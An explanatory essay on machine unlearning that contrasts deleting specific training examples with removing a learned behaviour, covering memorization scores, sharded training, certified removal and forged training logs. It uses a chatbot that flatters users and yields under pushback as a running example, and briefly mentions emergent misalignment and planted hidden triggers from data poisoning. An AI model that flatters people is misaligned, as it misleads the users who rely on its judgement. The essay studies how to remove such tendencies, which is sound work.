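# Erasing the influence of training data versus erasing a learned disposition

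## How single examples and groups of examples shape a trained model

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained model lose something it acquired in training. For example, a woman who gave a company her medical records withdraws her consent and asks the company to remove them from the model it built. Another company's chatbot flatters users, praising bad business plans and giving way whenever someone pushes back, and its engineers want to remove that tendency. Both could phrase the request as "make the model forget this". The woman's request specifies exactly which records to remove, but nobody has a list of the examples that made the chatbot flatter users. The flattery may come from many obliging replies scattered through the training text, and from ratings by people who preferred agreement, and perhaps no single reply or rating matters much.

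Much of the disagreement about what forgetting should mean comes from this difference in how training data shape a model.

### What training leaves behind

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text the model is likely to produce next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each of which makes the model slightly better at predicting a batch of examples. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of general text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller set of examples that the developer has chosen for a purpose, such as sample conversations with a helpful assistant.

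Training does not store the examples as separate entries. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that an engineer can find and delete a document in a training dataset, as in any database, but cannot cleanly find and remove that document's contribution to the weights after training.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish training from learning. Training means lowering a model's error on a finite dataset. Learning means lowering its error on the whole population the dataset came from, including cases it wasn't trained on. A network that fits ten thousand photographs of cats and dogs has trained on them, but it has learned to tell cats from dogs only if it also classifies new photographs correctly. Training usually produces learning, but not always.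 In overfitting, error on the training set keeps falling while error on new cases rises. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on anything else.

The two requests at the start correspond to the two halves of this distinction. Data deletion means removing the influence of a specified set of training examples; Triantafillou and colleagues call it "untraining". The specified examples form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. The standard for success is the retraining reference, the model that would have resulted from training on the retain set alone. (Researchers have turned closeness to that reference into a formal statistical guarantee.)

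Behaviour removal targets a capability or a disposition, regardless of which training examples produced it. A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts or trains it to try, such as planning the synthesis of a toxic compound. A disposition is what a model tends to do across many situations, such as flattering its users or giving the broadly harmful advice that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model can have a capability without the related disposition. For example, it may be able to write a fawning letter on request without flattering the user, and engineers who want to remove the tendency to flatter may have no objection to leaving that ability in place.

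Whatever the target, content can be removed from a model's weights or only suppressed. Suppression makes the content harder to get out of the model but leaves the information in its weights. A filter that blocks certain answers is the clearest example, since it doesn't change the weights at all. Training a model to reply "I don't know" does change them, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, still class it as a change in behaviour that leaves the influence of the data in place. They cite earlier experiments in which rewording a question, or a little more fine-tuning, brought back content that a model had supposedly lost.

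### Measuring what one example does

The most direct way to measure what a single example contributes is to train with it, train again without it, and compare. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this into a memorization score. Take a training procedure A, a dataset D, and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, and write f for the trained model. Then

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when f trains on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when f trains on D without i]

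The score uses probabilities because training is random. Two runs on the same data begin from different weights and end in slightly different models. A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. A score near 0 means that including the example made no difference to whether the model gets it right. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. The score is also called self-influence because it measures how an example affects the model's answer on that same example.

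Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the score with a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A network trained on this photograph can learn to predict "chair" for it, but nothing else in the data would lead to that prediction. The probability of "chair" is therefore high when the photograph is in the training data and close to zero when it is left out, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is near 1. An ordinary cat photograph with the right label scores near 0, because thousands of others support the same prediction.

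Correctly labelled pictures can also score high. Feldman observes that natural data have a long tail of rare subtypes (a particular bird from an odd angle, say) that appear only once or twice each. An algorithm cannot tell from one example whether it represents a rare but real subtype or is a fluke or a mistake, so to do well on the rare subtypes it has to memorize some flukes too. Feldman calculates the effect on error for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their subtype, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the best achievable. When a mislabelled example comes from a subtype with many examples, however, the others indicate the right label, and memorizing the wrong one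 can do harm.

Computing these scores directly from the definition would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated them by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and comparing, for each example, the networks trained with it and those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of those lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of randomly chosen images, so memorized examples evidently help the model classify other images too.

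Self-influence cannot register that worth, because it looks only at the example's own answer. Cross-influence is how much having trained on one example changes the model's answers on others. Triantafillou and colleagues write the influence of example i on another example j as

xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ when f trains on D] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ when f trains on D without i]

They take the notion from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). That paper's definition differs only in replacing the example with a randomly drawn record instead of leaving it out, which keeps the two datasets the same size. Feldman and Zhang had already used the version with deletion and called it influence. In either version, setting j equal to i gives self-influence.

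The cat labelled "chair" has high self-influence and helps with no other picture. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare bird may have equally high self-influence and also be why the model recognizes a second photograph of that bird. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorization, explains that cross-influence, unlike self-influence, separates the two cases. In CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one memorized training image clearly improved the answer on one test image. They then retrained without the training images in those pairs. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the test images in the pairs it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The damage reached beyond the deleted images, but not far, because most images belonged to a single pair and the two images in a pair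 usually looked alike.

Triantafillou and colleagues use two scores, self-influence and cross-influence, to predict what deleting a forget set will do. If both are low, the model does not change. If self-influence is high and cross-influence is low, the model fails only on the deleted examples. If both are high, its other answers also get worse. These predictions are sound as long as the scores are for the forget set as a whole. Scores for individual examples can be very misleading, as a small calculation shows.

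### A fact in one example, a pattern in a thousand

Ridge regression fits a linear rule to data while charging a penalty for large weights. In its simplest form there is one feature with one weight w, and the feature appears in n training examples, each with input 1 and target 1. The model's prediction is then just w. With a penalty of 1, the procedure picks the w that minimizes

n(1 − w)² + w²

The first term adds up the squared errors and pulls w towards 1. The second is the penalty and pulls w towards 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives n(1 − w) = w, and therefore

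w = n/(n + 1)

Suppose the model has two such features that never occur in the same example, so each weight settles independently. One feature stands for a fact, such as somebody's date of birth, and appears in only one example. Its weight is 1/2. If that example is deleted, the weight falls to 0, because nothing else in the data supports it. The other feature stands for a pattern, such as agreeing with the user, and appears in 1,000 examples. Its weight is 1,000/1,001, or 0.999. Deleting 900 of those examples lowers the weight to 100/101, or 0.990, a drop of less than one per cent. The weight reaches 0 only when all 1,000 are deleted.

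| Examples left | Weight | Drop from deleting one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | – |

The right-hand column, 1/(n(n + 1)), is the self-influence of one example, measured in predicted value instead of probability. It is also that example's cross-influence on every other example with the same feature, since they all share one weight. At n = 1,000, it is about one in a million. The thousand separate effects add up to about 0.001, but deleting all thousand examples together lowers the predicted value by 0.999. An auditor who scored the examples one by one would correctly find that each has almost no effect, but would miss their large combined effect.

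Triantafillou and colleagues remark that correctly deleting a forget set leaves the model unchanged if the set contains only examples with very low memorization scores. This holds if many similar examples remain in the retain set, which appears to be the situation they have in mind. It fails if the forget set contains all 1,000 examples, even though each one scores close to zero. They make a similar qualification when they discuss differential privacy, a family of training methods that add noise to limit the effect of any single record. A model trained this way needs no change when one record is deleted, but the guarantee weakens as more records are deleted. In the simplest case, the bound for k records is k times as loose.

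### Where a neural network differs

Language models show the dilution that the calculation predicts. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 further versions of GPT-Neo, a small language model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half or so of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 came in groups of five, each made up of an original and four copies in which the researchers had swapped one word or word fragment of the answer. Average self-influence, here the amount by which training on a record lowers the model's prediction loss on it, was 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. But the records with near-duplicates were easier to extract. When given only the question, the models reproduced their answers much more faithfully, scoring 0.363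 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts, against 0.070 for the unique records.

In the same experiment, some influences were negative, meaning that training on one record made the model worse at predicting another. The ridge example rules this out because the fact and the pattern occupy separate features and never interact, whereas in a network they share weights.

A network also builds its own features, whereas the calculation takes them as given. Feldman and Zhang in effect tested how much this matters. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer but the last, and retrained that layer on random subsets. The last layer is a linear model, similar to ridge regression. With only that layer retrained, 38 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. Almost all the memorization takes place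 in the earlier layers, where the features form.

The ridge example also leaves out time, since its answer does not depend on the order of the data. A network is trained through successive updates, and later ones can undo earlier ones. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compares memorized passages that are repeated in the training data with those that are not. Its measurements suggest that updates from other data constantly overwrite the repeated passages, and that repetition keeps restoring them. The unrepeated passages seem to be stored in a part of the weights that other updates mostly don't change. So a network may retain a single example for reasons unrelated to how many others resemble it, and it may lose a repeated passage if the repetition stops.

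In the calculation, the weight drops to exactly 0 once every supporting example is removed, but a language model may get to the same content by another route. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of the character from the training data and still have a model that produces something very like him, because models combine and extend what they have seen. The calculation also assumes we know which 1,000 examples carry the pattern, and the engineers with the flattering chatbot do not know this. The figure of 0.990 is therefore not a forecast for any real model, but it should still be true that a tendency with many independent supports can survive the loss of most of them.

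### How one word came to cover both requests

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" for reverting the effects of particular training data on a model. (Earlier work on removing examples from one type of classifier was called "decremental learning".) Their method suits the ridge example, where the fitted weight depends on the data through only two sums, the sum of the squared inputs and the sum of each input times its target, both equal to n. Deleting an example means subtracting its 1 from each sum and recomputing the weight, without going back to the other examples. Cao and Yang showed that many learning algorithms of the time could be written in terms of such sums. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, forgetting one corrupted sample took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

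People may want to erase the influence of training data for privacy, for security, since attackers can plant misleading examples, or for convenience. For example, a member of one laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search. In each of these cases, someone can identify the data that should be removed.

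European law then made privacy the main motive. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2014 that people have a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and Google had removed more than 170,000 links by that October, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, an article about Cao's work. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gave individuals a right to have organizations erase their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent, with exceptions for purposes such as free expression and scientific research. Article 17 does not mention trained models. Researchers commonly read it as covering them, but Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still in dispute. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post by researchers working on the problem, cites the regulation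 as the reason the problem is urgent. One method from those years split the training data into separate portions, so that a deletion request would require retraining on only one of them. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, judges methods of this sort impractical for a large model that has already finished training.

Generative models broadened the meaning of "unlearning". A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list, which stays the same after a deletion. A text or image generator can produce almost anything, and Bogen and colleagues trace how researchers came to ask for control over outputs as well as over the influence of data. Triantafillou and colleagues list the current targets of unlearning: toxic language, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted, the *Harry Potter* books, an artist's style, and knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. For the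 last of these, researchers often use WMDP, a set of test questions on biological, chemical and computer-security hazards. Yoon and colleagues observe that WMDP measures how far a model's accuracy on the questions falls and involves no defined subset of the training data.

By 2026, two groups wanted to limit the term "unlearning" to a single meaning, but they chose opposite ones. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion and find other names for its other uses. Triantafillou and colleagues would call data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept.

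## The view that forgetting means matching a model trained without the data

In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define machine unlearning in a sense close to Cao and Yang's from 2015. They hold that a deletion request names a precise forget set, and that a model has forgotten that set when nobody can distinguish the model from one retrained without it.

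The best argument for this definition is that it settles questions other definitions leave open. If someone asks a developer to make a model forget Stephen King, the request might cover the facts of his life, the plots of his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films based on them. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Reasonable people could draw these boundaries differently. Once a forget set is specified, nobody has to draw them, because the right answer is whatever a model trained on the retain set would say about King or Paris, even if nobody would have chosen that answer in advance.

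A fixed reference also makes it harder to present one result as another. Yoon and colleagues list many methods under the name of unlearning: filtering, training the model to refuse, lowering the probability of particular answers, scrambling the model's internal activity on a topic, and inserting a replacement fact. A retrained model might do none of these things and instead answer correctly from another source, get the answer half right, or be confidently wrong.

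### Exact and approximate deletion

Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set. Let Θ_R be a model trained on R, and Θ′ the model that a deletion method produces from the original model. Because training is random, each has a probability distribution over possible models. Exact deletion requires the two distributions to be the same for every D and F, though any particular pair of models may differ.

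The usual approximate version borrows its form from differential privacy. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

The set S represents a test that a suspicious outsider might apply. For example, it could contain all models that give a certain woman's diagnosis when asked. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds that limit. If 10% of retrained models would give the diagnosis, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001 the probability after deletion must lie between 9.0% and 11.1%. With ε = 1 it can lie anywhere between 3.7% and 27.2%, which is a much weaker guarantee. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact deletion again.

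It isn't enough for the new weights to be close to the retrained ones, as the ridge regression example shows. The weight for a date of birth was 1/2 with its one example and 0 without it. A method that reduced the weight to 0.001 would come very close to the reference, but anyone who saw 0.001 would know that the example had been in the training data, because retraining without the example always gives exactly 0. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues make this point with a similar linear model in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019).

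Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, object to weight-based standards for another reason: a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. This is a valid objection to standards that measure the distance between weights, but the (ε, δ) definition covers every set S of models, including the set of all models that give a particular answer, so a guarantee about the weights also applies to the outputs. As evidence, they compare one model from a certified deletion method with one retrained model and find that the two rely on visibly different parts of a forgotten image. Two retrained models might differ in the same way, so a single pair cannot show that the guarantee failed.

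Yoon and colleagues accept any reasonable measure of distance from a model retrained on R, whether it compares weights or behaviours, and don't require ε and δ. The choice of measure still affects whether a model counts as having forgotten. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models can pass tests on their outputs while their internal representations remain unlike those of a retrained model.

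### Sharded training

One way to achieve exact deletion is to organize training so that only a small part of it needs repeating. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, call their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

Suppose a company has 50,000 medical records. It randomly divides them into ten shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each shard, with no information passing between the models. To classify a new case, all ten models vote. If a woman withdraws her record and it is in the seventh shard, the company deletes it and retrains the seventh model on the other 4,999 records. The other nine models were not trained on her record, so they don't need to change. The deletion takes about a tenth of the computation of a full retraining.

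Slicing reduces the computation further. The company divides each shard into, say, five slices of 1,000 records. It trains the seventh model on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving a copy of the weights before adding each slice. If the woman's record is in slice 4, the company goes back to the copy saved before that slice and repeats the last two stages. With the same number of passes over the data at each stage, the five stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of computation, so the repeat takes 9 units out of 15. The average over the five slices is 11 out of 15. The average reduction never exceeds a third, however many slices there are.

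This is exact deletion, because the ten models now have the same distribution as ten models trained without the record. But the reference is also a group of ten small models, which may be worse than the single large model the company could have built. On two simple tasks, with 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled small batches of deletions 2.45 and 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet the process was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a network already trained on other images made the loss of accuracy much smaller. With ten shards of CIFAR-100, it was then about 4 points for the first guess and under 1 point for the top five.

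Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. Ten requests handled together affect 6.5 of ten shards on average, and thirty affect 9.6. A pattern with a thousand examples scattered at random would almost certainly appear in all ten, so the company would have to retrain everything. Sharding is therefore much better suited to removing the withdrawn medical record than to removing the chatbot's flattery.

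The guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to obtain a guarantee without that assumption, by drawing the shards independently of one another. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) extends the problem into an objection to the retraining standard itself. Suppose a model reveals something about the woman, and other people respond by withdrawing their own records. Which records remain now depends partly on hers, so even a model retrained perfectly on them could reveal something about her.

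### Certified removal by a Newton step

Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by calculating where it would have ended up. Their starting point is the influence function, a formula from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. If θ* stands for the trained weights and ℓ(x) for the model's loss, or error, on example x, the influence of x on the weights is

I(x) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

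Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on x rises fastest. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measure how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. I(x) is the rate at which the trained weights move when x counts for slightly more in training. In a dataset of N examples, each counts for 1/N, so deleting x should move the weights to roughly θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x). The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

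Guo and colleagues use a close relative of this estimate, a Newton step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

The trained weights are w*, and Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's share of the loss. H is now computed from the total loss on the remaining data, so the factor 1/N disappears.

In the ridge example, training on ten examples of a pattern gave a weight w of 10/11. The deleted example's loss, (1 − w)², has gradient −2/11 there, and the loss on the other nine examples plus the penalty has second derivative 20. The step is therefore −2/11 divided by 20, or −1/110, and the new weight is 10/11 − 1/110 = 0.9. Retraining on the nine examples gives exactly the same weight. The influence formula gives 0.901 because it uses the curvature with the tenth example still included.

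The step is exact here because squared error is a parabola, and a Newton step lands on the minimum of a parabola. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, the curvature changes, so the step misses the minimum slightly. That error could reveal the deleted example, as the weight of 0.001 did. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding noise, a random term b·w, to the loss when they first train the model, which shifts the minimum slightly. After a deletion, the weights are not quite at the minimum for the original b, but they are exactly at the minimum for a slightly different b. If the noise is large compared with the error, both values of b are about equally likely, and an outsider can't distinguish the deletion from a retraining run that happened to draw the other one.

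The misses add up, so the method keeps a running total of upper bounds on them and retrains from scratch when the total passes a limit fixed by ε, δ and the amount of noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a classifier trained on a million photographs of scenes supported more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. Preparing the model for that many deletions lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. In a separate test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped 3s and 8s took the largest steps and removing typical ones took the smallest, as expected if the model had memorized the odd ones.

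The scene classifier was a linear layer on top of a network that others had already trained on public photographs, and the certificate covers only that layer. Feldman and Zhang found that almost all memorization happens in the earlier layers, so a certificate for the last layer would mean little if a company had trained the whole network on private records. The loss of a deep network is not convex, or bowl-shaped, and Guo and colleagues state that their method doesn't support such losses. Researchers also dispute whether influence functions give good estimates for deep networks. *IMU* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found they often fail to predict the effect of retraining, and later work that challenged that study. Its own method calculates influence only for the last layer, where the loss is convex.

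### What deletion leaves and what it takes away

Deletion should not remove anything the model would also learn from the retain set. Suppose a newspaper's articles are removed from the training data, and one of them gave the date of an election that hundreds of other pages also give. A model retrained without the articles would still give the right date. Under this definition, as Triantafillou and colleagues observe, the model after deletion should get an example right if the retrained model does. Deletion would therefore have failed if the model could no longer give the date.

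According to Yoon and colleagues, many tests of unlearning get this wrong because they treat every fall in correct answers as progress. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, does use a retrained model, with a statistical test of whether it and the unlearned model differ in how strongly they prefer true answers to false ones. But several later papers use TOFU's questions without the retrained model, so a model that refuses everything gets an excellent score. Another benchmark, MUSE, compares privacy leakage with that of a retrained model, but for overlap with the original text it simply counts less as better.

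The same principle has an awkward result for the flattering chatbot. If the engineers find and delete 900 of the 1,000 examples behind the flattery, the retraining reference will flatter almost as much as before. Under this definition the deletion has succeeded and the chatbot may go on flattering. Yoon and colleagues would say that the engineers wanted alignment with a policy and should call it that. (Triantafillou and colleagues, by contrast, want a definition that covers the whole behaviour.)

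The definition is much more demanding when a skill came only from the deleted data. Yoon and colleagues call such a general ability or habit a derived capability, because it comes from the forget set and extends beyond its examples. In their main case, a developer trains its own model on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's leading model. Several companies forbid this use of their models' outputs. The developer's model becomes better at mathematics in general, and the other company then demands that the model be made to unlearn the solutions.

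If the developer trained the model to refuse the original problems, it would reproduce none of the solutions but keep what it had gained from them. Suppose the model solved 50% of new problems before training on the solutions and 70% afterwards, and that a model retrained without them solves 50%. Successful deletion would bring the score back to about 50%. A score of 70% would show that the influence remains, and a score of 30% would show that the method had destroyed abilities the developer had obtained legitimately. The test should therefore use new problems and compare the model's score with the retrained model's. Yoon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples to cause a harmful behaviour. In that case, successful deletion should remove the behaviour.

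They admit that this is often uncomfortable, since a forget set may have contributed to abilities that everyone values. But by their definition, a method designed to keep a skill that came from the forget set is not unlearning. I find it hard to see how else a deletion claim could have any force in the mathematics case, because what the developer took was the general skill itself.

### Doing without the retrained model

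Most developers cannot feasibly retrain a frontier model to answer one deletion request, and some no longer have all the original data. Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition can be right even when it is hard to meet. Instead of full retraining, they suggest that a developer repeat only the fine-tuning stage that used the forget set, run the comparison on a smaller model, or use a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. If none of these works, the developer should claim only what it can show, such as that the model no longer discloses certain information. In the slides for their conference talk, Yoon and colleagues concede that nobody can check indistinguishability directly.

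The reply works best for fine-tuning. The developer probably added the mathematical solutions in one late stage of training and may well have a copy of the model from just before it. For web pages scattered through pretraining, no such copy exists, and a small model may never acquire the derived capability that the test is meant to detect.

Another difficulty would remain even with more computing power. Language models are trained in several stages. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study deletion methods that use only gradients from the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set to make the model worse at it. They prove that two linear models trained on the same data in different orders diverge exponentially fast under the same gradient ascent.

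In a model with a single weight, each step of gradient ascent on a squared error pushes the weight away from its target by a fixed fraction of the current gap. If that fraction is 10%, any difference between two models' weights also grows by 10% a step, so weights that start at 0.90 and 0.91 are about 1.17 apart after 50 steps. The two models therefore can't both stay near one retraining reference. Giving each order of training its own reference doesn't solve this, because the two references stay a fixed distance apart while the models keep separating.

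Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in four different orders. After each order, they made the model unlearn the safety-training dataset. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the safe refusals by 7.9 when that dataset had come first, and by only 0.18 when it had come last. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics also varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

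They conclude that the field should reconsider its definition when a model's training history is unavailable. The result seems to me to count more against the methods than the definition. It means that a developer with only a finished model and a forget set has little basis for claiming to have matched retraining. It doesn't apply to methods that use the retain set, to certified procedures with stronger access to the model or data, or to methods like SISA that prepare for deletion during training.

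### When the retrained model is not what anyone wants

A retrained model may make things up about a subject because the deleted data were its only good source. It may also still answer a question that the person who requested deletion wanted it not to answer. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but say they concern a different goal. Deletion is meant to remove the data's influence, not to guarantee accuracy or silence. A company that wants the model to decline a question it could answer from the retain set has adopted a policy about outputs, and should say so and test for that.

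Alkhatib and colleagues ask whether people should prefer a model that never trained on someone's data but may still reveal private information about that person, or one that trained on the data but is guaranteed not to reveal such information. They prefer the second. The woman with the medical records might agree, if the retrained model could infer her diagnosis from records her relatives supplied. But she might also object to a company profiting from records she had withdrawn, even if its model revealed nothing private about her. In their reply, Yoon and colleagues separate these two complaints properly, but they don't say which one a company should address first.

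*Forget Unlearning* raises a different objection, that the retraining standard rules out valid ways of deleting data. If a company replaced its model with a blank one, the blank model would reveal nothing about the woman's record but would not match a retrained model, so the standard is stricter than privacy alone requires.

Yoon and colleagues are more flexible about the word "unlearning". They would accept it as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier came with its own guarantee and test.

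### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether deletion has taken place. They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder hands over an identical brick that another friend lent and that is still in the box. The castle is unchanged, but it could have been built without the first friend's brick.

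Training allows the same exchange because each update uses the average gradient of a batch of examples. Suppose two examples in a batch would push a weight by 0.2 and 0.8, for an average of 0.5. Two other examples, with pushes of 0.4 and 0.6, have the same average. If someone asks the company to delete the 0.8 example, the company can rewrite its training log to show the second pair instead. The log still matches the unchanged weights, and the deleted example no longer appears in it. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they prove that it becomes easier as batches grow, because the averages of large batches are nearly alike.

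They tested the idea on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For individual updates that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that best reproduced the update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the originals. Even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

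If forgetting means having weights that the retain set could have produced, a company can meet the standard by doing nothing. The company also can't use its training log to prove that it retrained honestly. Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether data has been deleted depends on the procedure that produced the weights, and that an outside auditor has to check that procedure.

Yoon and colleagues don't reply to this argument; they cite the paper only as an example of gradient ascent. Their definition still survives most of it, because it compares how likely each model is under two procedures. It therefore doesn't matter that the same weights can arise from both. Thudi and colleagues answer that a company could also choose its batches to make the two distributions the same, but that would change the training procedure, which the definition holds fixed. Bourtoule and colleagues, who include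 two of the same researchers, had already noted in 2019 that models trained on different data can have the same weights. The argument does rule out certifying deletion by inspecting the finished model.

Forging also has limits. In the ridge example, no batch from the retain set can imitate the effect of the single date of birth, because no other example affects that weight. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that batches suitable for forging are vanishingly rare unless someone engineers them. This makes accidental forging unlikely, but gives less assurance against a company that deliberately searches for such batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a defence based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds protections against two known ways of forging.

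*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) also ties deletion to the training procedure. It proves that if a deletion method is guaranteed to work for every possible training algorithm, the method must give nearly the same result when the trained model is replaced by one with every weight set to zero. Such a method makes no real use of the trained model, so it can do no better than retraining. Any method that has a proof and uses less compute than retraining must therefore rely on knowing how the model was trained. SISA splits the data before training, and Guo and colleagues add noise to a convex loss. Developers of large language models usually don't do either of these.

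## The view that forgetting should reach the whole behaviour the examples illustrate

Triantafillou and colleagues accept that data deletion may leave the chatbot flattering its users. But they would say the engineers collected their examples to illustrate a habit and wanted to remove the whole habit, including any part that came from examples they never found.

The argument rests on a distinction between training and learning, which the reverse processes are meant to mirror. Learning generalizes from the training examples to new cases, so "unlearning" should generalize from the forget set to the rest of the behaviour. "Untraining" undoes only the fit to particular examples.

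### A reference model that lacks examples nobody has found

Let D be the training data, A the training procedure and B the behaviour. S_full is the set of all examples in D that capture B, and the forget set S contains some representative members of S_full. A forgetting method U receives the trained model A(D), the forget set and the training data. In the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues sketch, it achieves unlearning if

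U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable in distribution from A(D ∖ S_full)

The right-hand side is a model trained on everything except S_full, whereas for data deletion it would be A(D ∖ S). The method receives the same inputs in both cases, but for unlearning it has to match a model trained without examples that nobody has identified. "Indistinguishable" could mean the (ε, δ) inequalities or some other statistical distance, and the choice is left to later work.

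In the ridge regression example, suppose the forget set holds 100 of the 1,000 examples of agreeing with the user. The trained weight is 0.9990. Data deletion should lower it to 900/901, or 0.9989, while behaviour removal should lower it to 0.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing of a dataset of shapes, in which circles are more common than stars. The original model gets every shape right. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect data deletion, the model still gets the two deleted circles right because it can learn from the remaining circles, but it gets the deleted star wrong because too few stars are left. After behaviour removal, where the behaviour is "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong, whether or not the shape was in the forget set, and still gets all the other shapes right.

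The drawing assumes that a model trained without circles or stars would fail on all of them. But a real model trained without any picture of Spiderman may still draw something very like him. The definition would then allow a model to keep drawing him after unlearning, because the standard is still a retrained model, not the absence of the behaviour.

### Where the two goals give different answers

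Data deletion and behaviour removal differ most when the model has memorized nothing in the forget set and many similar examples remain in the rest of the training data. Data deletion then leaves the model unchanged, whereas removing the behaviour that the same few examples illustrate requires a large change.

Differential privacy produces the same contrast by design. A model trained with it already meets the (ε, δ) standard for deleting a single record, but it may have learned the behaviour well from many records together, and removing the behaviour would then take substantial work.

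The caveat about larger groups of records, which Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, matters greatly in practice. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. For 100 records the bound becomes 100ε, or 10, and the factor can reach about 22,000, which is no practical guarantee. The guarantee has to weaken for larger groups if private training is to be useful. If it held at full strength for groups of any size, the procedure would have to produce nearly the same model with no data at all, so the model could not learn anything.

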